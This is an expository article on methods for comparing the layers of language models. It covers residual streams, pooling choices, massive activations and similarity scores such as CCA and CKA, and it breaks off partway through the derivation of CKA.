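# Comparing the Layers of Language Models: Methods, Tools and Their Limits

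## What a layer is and how researchers compare layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, that share the same design. Each layer revises a list of thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment, and these numbers have no labels to explain what they mean.

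One way to study a language model is to compare its layers. Researchers run the same texts through the model and record the numbers at every layer. They then examine which layers sort the texts in the same way, at what depth grammar or meaning can be read from those numbers, and which layers could be removed without much harm to the model's performance. They usually condense the recordings into a score, a coloured grid or a scatterplot, and interpret the result by eye.

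### From text to activations

Before the first layer, the model splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put d at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer l as follows, where h_l stands for the vectors of all tokens as they enter the layer:

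$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{Feedforward}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Attention lets tokens exchange information. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each gives a token a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. The feedforward step processes each token separately. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), this step multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d numbers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a final function turns the scores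 into probabilities for the next token.

For comparing layers, the plus signs matter most. Neither step replaces a token's vector; both add to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. (Elhage and colleagues count attention and feedforward as a layer each. Most comparison studies count the pair as one.)

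A token's vector at one point in this process is called an activation, or hidden state. If a researcher feeds in n texts and keeps one vector per text at layer 10, the result is an activation matrix with n rows and d columns. Doing the same at layer 11 gives a second matrix, and researchers compare the two layers by comparing these matrices. The rows line up, since row 17 comes from the same text in both, but the columns are difficult to match.

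### Why the columns do not match one to one

Correlating two layers column by column presumes that each column means something by itself, which need not be true. If a model encodes past tense as the north-east direction in the plane of its first two dimensions, rotating that plane by 45 degrees puts tense along a single axis. The model's predictions stay exactly the same as long as every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it gets the matching rotation. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no "privileged basis", a set of axes with a special status. *ARO* (2026) gives the exact condition for a common type of transformer: the token embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation. Ferrando and colleagues explain that neurons inside the feedforward step are an exception, because a nonlinear function that acts on each number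 separately breaks the symmetry.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small research model, and concludes that their axes differ by what looks like a random rotation. A dictionary of features learned on one run failed completely on another. One fitted rotation raised its explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99, but the features' firing patterns still matched only partly. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) similarly found that older models with different architectures had rather similar representations overall but different individual neurons.

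Layers of the same model are easier to compare. They share a coordinate system, because any rotation has to apply to the whole stack. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) tested this in *Tracing Representation Progression*, mainly on a vision transformer. They computed cosine similarity, which changes when one layer rotates relative to another, and CKA, which ignores rotation. They found that the two scores followed the same trend and inferred little or no rotation between layers. Dimension 5 at layer 10 is therefore the same coordinate as dimension 5 at layer 11. That dimension may not represent anything on its own, though, because a property can lie along a direction that mixes many dimensions. A later layer can also erase the property from that direction and write it along another.

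The theory also doesn't hold exactly in trained models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) summarises evidence that training gives certain axes different statistics from the rest, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a commonly suspected cause, the Adam training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. Some of these axes carry massive activations, values far larger than all others. These help little with matching columns because they distinguish only a few dimensions and leave the others as arbitrary as before.

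Most similarity scores avoid the problem by comparing rows with rows. Rotation doesn't change the distances and angles between texts, which can also be used to compare matrices with different numbers of columns.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike anyway

Layer l+1 receives everything that layer l received, plus an update. If the update is at right angles to the stream and one fifth as long, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the update is 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.98. If the update is half as long as the stream, the similarity is still about 0.89. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports this pattern in every layer of the OPT family of models except the first: the cosine similarity between the stream and the update is close to 0, and the stream is so much longer that its cosine similarity before and after a step is close to 1.

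The imbalance tends to grow with depth. Each addition lengthens the stream, which makes its direction harder for later layers to change. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the length of each layer's update relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Jiang and colleagues also prove the general pattern that similarity to a given later layer rises steadily as one approaches it. Their proof assumes that the trained network moves its inputs along a shortest path from start to finish. They concede that real networks do this only approximately.

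This similarity does not require training. When Wu and colleagues ran models with random weights, the layers within each model were again highly similar. High similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore to be expected in any transformer, and by itself it shows only the effect of adding each layer's output to its input.

High similarity between the activations of adjacent layers also does not show that a layer did nothing. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single sparse autoencoder applied across all layers of a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Because adjacent layers had similar activations, the researchers expected features to stay active over many layers, but on individual prompts many were active at only one.

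### Three questions that studies run together

Researchers usually use a similarity score to test whether two layers arrange the same inputs alike, a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) to find what information they can read from a layer, and an intervention, which changes the model and records the effect, to find what the model uses. An answer to one of these three questions is often mistaken for an answer to another.

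Two layers can arrange texts differently and still contain the same readable information. Stretching an activation matrix tenfold along one direction changes the distances between texts and may change every text's nearest neighbours, but a linear probe can still recover the same property by shrinking the corresponding weight. Two layers can also place texts almost identically but differ in one low-variance direction that carries the property of interest. Such directions can matter a great deal. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, the part of the residual stream that reaches the output on tightly constrained prompts has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands.

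A model may not use all the information that a classifier can recover from its layers. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) describe a study of a translation system in which a classifier recovered tense from the internal vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. They object that most such work measures correlation and does not establish causation. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) also warn, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, that a pattern may be present even if their probe does not find it.

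An experiment by Csordás and colleagues, who skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, shows the gap between arrangement and use. Layers in the second half were as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. But they would look dispensable if judged by the small updates they make, or by how little skipping one changed what the later layers computed. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) makes the general point that a hidden layer has meaning only relative to what reads it.

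### One study from start to finish

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, asked whether independently trained models pass through the same sequence of arrangements. Their study is a good example because they use an ordinary workflow and state their choices.

**Choosing the texts.** They drew 2,048 texts at random from OpenWebText, a collection dominated by news articles, so any score they computed holds for that sample. Different questions call for different texts. For example, *LinguaMap* (2026), which studies where languages diverge inside a model, uses pairs of prompts with the same meaning in English and another language.

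Researchers differ in which tokens they use when they record a layer's activations. Wolfram and Schein took the residual stream at the end of each layer and kept only the last token, which is the only one that can attend to the whole text. *LinguaMap* averages over all tokens instead. Wu and colleagues kept the last token of each word, so each row in their matrices represents a word rather than a text.

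Researchers build one matrix per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so it yields 32 matrices of 2,048 rows by 4,096 columns. Gemma-2-9B yields 42 matrices with 3,584 columns each. Columns cannot be matched across these two models.

To compare two layers, Wolfram and Schein found each text's 10 nearest neighbours in each layer, which are the 10 other texts with the closest activations by cosine distance. They then counted how many of the 10 the two layers shared. The mutual nearest neighbours score is the average share over all texts. Both the number of neighbours and the distance measure are choices. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma shared 7 of 10 neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

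Some researchers draw a projection, which is a two-dimensional map of the activations. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses three kinds of projection, along with similarity curves over depth, to divide a model into three stages.

Researchers plot the scores as a grid, with one cell for each pair of layers and a colour showing that pair's score. For Llama and Gemma, the grid is 32 by 42 cells.

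The grids showed a bright diagonal because layers at the same relative depth agreed most. Wolfram and Schein found this pattern across 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it was statistically significant for every pair of models. They conclude that models share a progression of arrangements, stretched or squeezed to fit each model's depth. They do not claim to know what the arrangements are about. Many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, but they found nothing that its neighbours at the later layers had in common. They present their score only as evidence that some shared property exists, not as the correct score.

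The same workflow can give inconclusive results when early choices leave too little data to compare. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares activations at five depths in several models, using 128 prompts about housing. It reduces the prompts to four group averages, so each score depends only on how the six distances between them rank. Every confidence interval included zero, and the models deviated in different directions at different depths.

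### Where the workflow comes from

Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman was already clustering and projecting the hidden states of small language networks, as Belinkov and Glass recount. The idea of comparing rows with rows came from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, where no one can say which model unit corresponds to which cell or scanner channel. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), they proposed computing the dissimilarity between every pair of stimuli in each system and then comparing the two tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) call this the "dissimilarity trick". *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists stages of processing within one brain or model among the things the method can compare.

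Researchers on neural networks took up RSA in the late 2010s, alongside newer scores such as CKA. They most often studied BERT, a Google model whose attention runs in both directions. Tenney and colleagues trained probes across its layers and found that information about parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrase structure, semantic roles, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto a city, then switched to a sports team after the semantic role had become clear. Kawin Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), compared layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to the next. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) still uses the original RSA method, correlating word similarities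 at each layer with similarities derived from word associations.

### What people use it for

Plotting how a property varies across layers helps researchers narrow down which of a model's dozens of layers to probe or edit. Comparing layers can also help them choose which ones to train further. Wu and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning mostly altered the higher layers, so they froze the lower ones and got comparable performance in less time.

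Pruning is a riskier application. Deleting a layer seems unlikely to do much harm if its output nearly equals its input. Csordás and colleagues cite work that removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but hurt performance in mathematics. A follow-up on the Qwen2.5 family, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), again finds that depth is under-used across model sizes and training methods. It also calls for better-validated measures of effective depth.

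The most ambitious comparisons are between different models. If a small model and a large one solve a task in the same way, researchers could study the small one instead of the large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models do this. They make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the task, then check whether they can use similarity to distinguish a model's own variants from the other model. On a task of completing sentences with the right person's name, their measure of agreement averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of the models' circuits had found the same division between the families.

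## Choosing which activations to record

Before computing a score, a researcher has to choose where in each layer to record activations, how to turn tokens into rows of the activation matrix, how to rescale the values and which texts to use. These choices matter because a few activations in a language model are thousands of times larger than the rest, and a score can depend almost entirely on whether the matrix contains them.

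### The point inside the layer

Researchers usually record the residual stream at the end of each layer. Because the stream accumulates each layer's output, neighbouring layers look alike. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) instead records the outputs of the attention and feedforward steps before they are added to the stream, so two neighbouring layers score high only when their updates are similar. However, CKA ignores overall scale, so a layer that adds almost nothing to the stream counts as much as one that changes it a great deal.

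Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, recorded activations at 11 points in every layer, including the normalised input to each step, the intermediate products of attention and both outputs. They scored all pairs of points with CKA and reduced each point's similarities to one coordinate. They then averaged the 11 coordinates in each layer, so each layer's result combines quite different computations.

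It also matters whether the recording comes before or after normalisation. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) measured the average length of the residual stream vector in Phi-2, a 32-layer model, as 26 at layer 2 and 132 at layer 28. Normalisation removes this growth before the stream enters the feedforward step. Distances in the raw stream therefore grow with depth even where the growth has no effect on the rest of the model. For this reason, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) normalises each vector before training classifiers.

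### Which tokens become rows

Researchers can pool a text's token activations into one row by keeping the last token's, averaging them all, or taking the largest value in each dimension (max pooling). *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 17 concepts, such as toxicity or academic tone, it tested how well a linear classifier could separate passages with the concept from passages without it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

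The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, averaged 0.780, while keeping the last token averaged 0.764. The gap widened to between 0.042 and 0.113 on six concepts of moderate difficulty. Keeping the first token was among the worst rules, as expected in models where the first token cannot attend to later tokens. Agarwal picked each model's layer by how well plain averaging worked there, which could favour similar rules, but the rankings barely changed at the other layers tested.

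Other comparisons are less clear. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that averaging beat the last token on sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015 AUROC in three models, but none of the differences was significant. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that averaging and max pooling gave similar results, and that last-token results were sometimes unstable across models. The last token does much better when the task is to predict the next token. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports that, for Llama3-8B on short stories, the correct token was among the top ten guesses 91% of the time with the last token and 56% with averaging.

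Most of these results come from classifiers, which can learn to give a huge but uninformative coordinate a small weight. Cosine similarity and CKA have no learned weights, so a pooling rule that makes little difference to a classifier can badly distort a similarity score.

Some researchers, including Lee and colleagues, skip pooling and make every token a row. The rows then line up only if the text was tokenized the same way in both recordings. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares activations for clean and altered texts, and notes that typos and synonyms can change the tokenization. Translations have the same problem, and *LinguaMap* averages over tokens partly because tokenization differs so much between its languages.

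Recording a fixed special token can also make CKA misleading at the first layer. BERT-style models put a CLS token at the front of every text, and researchers often use its vector to represent the whole text. Before the first layer, that vector is identical for every text. CKA begins by centring the data, or subtracting each column's mean, which turns identical rows into zeros. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports a CKA near zero between the first layer's input and output, but for this reason the score doesn't show that the first layer changes the vector more than other layers do. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa with and without that layer, average performance differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

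The tokens can also come from the model's own output. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) records activations while the model writes its answer, so on reasoning tasks they reflect the solution as well as the wording of the question. The rows then also depend on what the model happened to write.

### Which texts, and how many

Lee and colleagues show that the choice of texts can change a result substantially. They compared six base models with versions trained to reason, and looked for the run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates had moved most. They first used 87 problems, each 200 to 300 characters long, from the mathematics dataset MATH. When they switched to problems from the harder AIME 2024 competition, the selected layers overlapped with the first selection in only two of the six models, and with AIME 2025 problems they overlapped in none.

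To test which selection was meaningful, they copied the weights of the selected layers from the reasoning model into a third version of the model, trained to follow instructions. They tested each copy on the problems used to select its layers. The layers selected with MATH beat the average of three random spans of the same width in five of six models, those selected with AIME 2024 in three, and those selected with AIME 2025 in one. They suspect that texts beyond a model's ability are less informative, but concede that the sets also differed in content and size, and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

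The number of rows matters most in relation to the number of columns. If a matrix has 4,096 columns and no more than 4,097 rows in general position, some linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of the rows, even a random one. Having few rows also raises the similarity that unrelated matrices get by chance. Using tokens as rows gives far more rows, but tokens from the same text are not independent because they share a context. In Agarwal's design, with 700 passages on each side, the 95% interval for a single test fold was still about ±0.028 AUROC.

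### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Take two unrelated vectors that both have the value 100 in one coordinate. Their other coordinates are random, with a combined length of 10. In thousands of dimensions the random parts are almost at right angles, so they add almost nothing to the inner product:

$$\cos \approx \frac{100^2 + 0}{100^2 + 10^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.99$$

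The cosine would be 1 if the random parts were identical and 9,900/10,100, or about 0.98, if they were exact opposites. Differences between the two texts can therefore only move the cosine between 0.98 and 1.

Real models come close to this. Ethayarajh had found that the vectors for any two words in GPT-2's last layer point in almost the same direction, an unevenness called anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine similarity of random token pairs into the contributions of single dimensions. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions accounted for over 99% of the average similarity. They called such dimensions "rogue", though most later work calls them outlier dimensions. These dimensions can also determine which tokens look alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities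 explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

After putting all dimensions on the same scale, Timkey and van Schijndel found that similarities between words in late layers matched human judgments at least as well as those in middle layers. Earlier researchers, who had not rescaled the dimensions, had found that similarities in the last layers no longer matched human judgments, and concluded that those layers had become specialised for the training task.

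Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described a more extreme case. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In one middle-layer recording of LLaMA2-7B they found four such values among about 40,000. The largest was about 2,000, against a median of 0.2. The values always lay in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30. (So for a one-sentence text that ends in its only full stop, last-token pooling reads exactly the wrong place in this model.)

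An outlier dimension has large values at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single very large value at one token. The two need not occur in the same dimension. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B by an established definition, and none of them contained a massive activation.

The model's predictions depend on these values being present, but hardly at all on their small variations from text to text, so the values are close to constant in a comparison of texts. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages did no harm. Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, and the predictions hardly changed. However, they did this in the last layers, while Sun and colleagues intervened where the values first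 appear, with nearly the whole model still to run.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. It links their emergence to that layer's normalisation and weights. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) traced them to the feedforward step of layer 2 of a Llama model. They also found that fine-tuning the model for speech recognition created new massive activations in the middle of the input. The affected tokens' activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's and were oversized in the same dimensions.

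*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how dimensions with large average magnitudes affect a comparison between two Qwen3 models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model solved about 24% of a set of mathematics problems and the larger one 83%. When the researchers removed the 1% of dimensions with the largest average magnitude, the cosine similarity of paired layers, computed with a fixed linear map between the two widths, fell from 0.88 to 0.29.

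### Why middle layers look compressed

Massive activations also explain much of the "compression valley", a well-known pattern in which entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of many models and recovers towards the end. The entropy is calculated from a matrix whose rows are the activations of all tokens in one text at one layer. The matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the rows extend along successive directions. The entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k², and it is low when a few directions account for nearly all of the sum of squares. Some researchers took the valley as a sign that the model was discarding irrelevant information.

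Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long row is enough to cause the drop. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Measuring every row along the first token's direction gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

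where α, between 0 and 1, says how well the other tokens line up with the first. Suppose 1,000 tokens have length 1 and the first has length 1,000. Then c is 1,000, and a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total, however varied the other tokens are.

In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, this bound nearly equalled the measured entropy. To test the cause, the researchers removed what the first layer's feedforward step adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In other models, they had to remove the feedforward contribution at several layers. Gemma 7B instead creates the imbalance by shrinking the other tokens.

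Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the compression as useful to the model, and point out that linear classifiers do best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through. The compression may be useful, but the entropy is weak evidence for this, because where the bound is nearly exact, the entropy mostly reflects the length of one token's activation vector. A researcher would have to leave that token out to learn how the others are spread.

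### A small study in which the scores disagreed

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) encountered several of these problems in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, which tests whether one model's activations can be translated into another's and used there. Three of the models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, generate text from left to right. For the fourth, FLAN-T5-base, the study uses activations from the encoder, whose attention runs in both directions.

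The similarity analysis used 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms. At first, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words in the left-to-right models, including random pairs. The first position (position 0) caused this. If its vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, it makes up almost all of a 20-token average, whatever the words are. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore dropped it from the average.

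The next problem came from the scores. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the study compared the trained models with copies that had random weights. These are the middle-layer results:

| Score | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes (similarity after the best rotation) | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

CKA indicated that training had destroyed nearly all similarity between the two models, while mutual nearest neighbours gave the expected order. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few oversized dimensions in the trained models. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not report CKA without those dimensions, and Cárdenas Piepereit made nearest neighbours the main score only after seeing the problem.

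The choice of score also affected whether architecture appeared to matter. CKA was higher among the three left-to-right models (0.16 to 0.42) than between any of them and FLAN-T5 (at most 0.11), which suggests that it does. But the two ranges overlapped when similarity was measured with nearest neighbours.

The study then trained a small network to translate middle-layer activations from one model to another. For the three pairs of left-to-right models, translated activations matched the right question out of 20 test questions 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

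In the last test, the study inserted the translated activation into the second model during text generation and checked whether the output resembled the source question. The first position was a problem here too, because overwriting it ruined the rest of the output, so the study used the last prompt token instead. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the test succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the study inserted the activation for a wrong question (p = 0.047 after correction). Both pairs with Mistral-7B as the second model scored 0 of 30. Even the successful outputs only loosely resembled the source question. For example, when the study inserted the activation for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

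These results come from 24 concept pairs, 20 test questions, 30 trials per model pair and models of at most 7 billion parameters. The comparison with untrained models covers only one model pair, because the others did not fit in memory. The study gives good reason to be cautious about position 0 and unadjusted CKA, but it is too small to settle which score is best or when activations can be transferred.

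### Remedies and what each one discards

The simplest fix is to drop the first position. Tuomi leaves out the first 16. Dropping the first position loses little when it holds a special start token, but in models without one, it removes the first piece of the text. It can also miss massive activations elsewhere, such as those at a full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, at words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B, and in the middle of the input in the fine-tuned speech models of Anand and colleagues. Excluding any token whose vector is far longer than the median would catch these cases, though two models might then lose different rows.

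Subtracting the mean removes whatever all texts share. In the cosine example, it removes the 100 and leaves a similarity near 0. Centring helps less if the large coordinate varies. Suppose the coordinate is 80 in half the texts and 120 in the other half. After centring, it is −20 or +20, and the cosine between two unrelated texts is about 0.8 if they fall in the same half and about −0.8 if they don't. Timkey and van Schijndel saw this in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where subtracting the mean did not help.

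The mean also affects the model's computation. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along its mean direction at layer 10 of Phi-2, about nine times as many feedforward neurons fired strongly. The mean varies with the type of text. Mean directions from different prose samples had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 with each other, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean direction from code. If a sample contains both prose and code, subtracting one common mean leaves the difference between their means in the data.

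Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. It worked best of the methods Timkey and van Schijndel tried. But it gives a dimension of pure noise the same weight as any other, and it makes the score depend on the choice of axes, so two matrices that differ only by a rotation will usually no longer match perfectly.

Other researchers delete the largest dimensions. *How Perturbations Propagate* removes the five with the highest variance before computing CKA, and Yang and colleagues removed the top 1%. Deletion discards any information in those dimensions, and the number to delete is arbitrary. Timkey and van Schijndel tested a related method that removes the directions of greatest variance, and found its results very sensitive to how many they removed. Deletion can also harm training even when it is right for measurement. When Yang and colleagues left the large dimensions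 out of the signal that trained their small model to imitate the larger one, the small model's score on mathematics problems fell from 11% to 6%.

Rank-based scores such as mutual nearest neighbours use only the order of similarities, not how far apart the texts are, so they do not distinguish a tight cluster from a loose one. A large constant coordinate does little harm because it brings all similarities closer together but mostly preserves their order. A large coordinate that varies does change the order. In the example with 80 and 120, nearly all of a text's nearest neighbours come from its own half. Rank-based scores therefore still need a check for oversized dimensions.

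## Scores that measure the similarity of two layers

A similarity score takes two activation matrices whose rows correspond to the same n inputs and returns one number. There are several families of scores, which differ in which changes to the activations leave the score unchanged, so two layers can be identical by one score and clearly different by another.

In a small example with four inputs, layer X has columns a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Layer Y has columns 10a and b, so it is X stretched tenfold along one dimension. The four rows of X are the corners of a square with sides of 2, and the rows of Y are the corners of a 20 by 2 rectangle. In each layer, the two columns average zero and are uncorrelated, so most of the scores are easy to work out by hand.

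In the formulas below, X and Y have centred columns, and ‖M‖_F (the Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w_X,\, w_Y} \text{corr}(Xw_X,\; Yw_Y)$$

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower matrix has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations ρ_i or of their squares. In the example, weighting Y's first column by 0.1 recovers a exactly, and b is already the same in both layers. Both correlations are 1, so CCA scores the square and the rectangle as identical.

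CCA depends only on the set of columns that can be formed as linear combinations of the existing ones. Any invertible linear map, such as a rotation, a stretch or a shear, leaves that set unchanged, so a direction of faint noise counts as much as the direction with the most variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes two variants meant to correct this.

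SVCCA first reduces each matrix to its principal components, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, and keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. In layer Y, the direction of a accounts for 400/404 (99.01%) of the variance, so SVCCA discards b from Y and compares what is left. The score is still 1, but it now describes only one dimension.

PWCCA keeps all the correlations and gives more weight to those whose weighted sum more strongly resembles the original columns of X. Each weight adds up absolute values over those columns, so rotating X changes the weights. The weights also come from X alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

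### The argument against ignoring every linear map

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that a score with CCA's invariance becomes useless when a layer has at least as many columns as inputs. Suppose X and Y both have n rows and d ≥ n columns, and no row in either matrix is a combination of the others. Adding d − n suitable rows to each gives two square, invertible matrices, X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A score that ignores invertible maps cannot distinguish X from XA, so it must give X and Y the same similarity to any third layer, whatever the two contain. (Centring the columns uses up one dimension, so the problem then starts at d = n − 1.)

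Language models easily meet this condition. Wolfram and Schein's matrices for Llama and Gemma had more columns than rows, so CCA would almost certainly have given every pair of layers they compared a score of 1.

More inputs would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also object that a score unaffected by stretching discards information about how much a layer varies in each direction. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a layer changes how the next one learns. The researchers also found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components.

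Earlier researchers argued for CCA's invariance on the grounds that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible map. This argument is less convincing for a transformer's residual stream, because the Norm step divides each vector by its size before it reaches the next layer, and later weights generally cannot undo a stretch after that division. CCA's invariance is still appropriate for studying what a linear probe could recover from a layer, given plenty of inputs, since a probe can undo a stretch. It is too broad for studying how the layer arranges its inputs.

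### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares inputs with inputs. The Gram matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of rows of X, and YYᵀ does the same for Y. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between these two matrices. If one writes each Gram matrix out as a long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two lists. For inner products, this simplifies to

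$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

This version is called linear CKA. Its numerator sums the squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y, so the columns don't have to be matched one to one.

Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity between inputs. The usual choice is a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), where a small σ gives more weight to close pairs. With K and L as the two tables of similarities and H as the matrix that subtracts row and column means, the general formula is

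$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistical measure of dependence. It grows when the activations grow, and dividing by the square root removes that effect.

In the example, YᵀX has 40 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The numerator is 40² + 4² = 1,616 and the denominator is √32 × √160,016, or about 2,263. Linear CKA is therefore about 0.71, whereas CCA gives 1.

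Kornblith and colleagues explain such gaps by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components. Let u_X^i be the i-th component of X, written as a list of n scores with length 1, and let λ_X^i be the sum of squares along it, which is proportional to its variance. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

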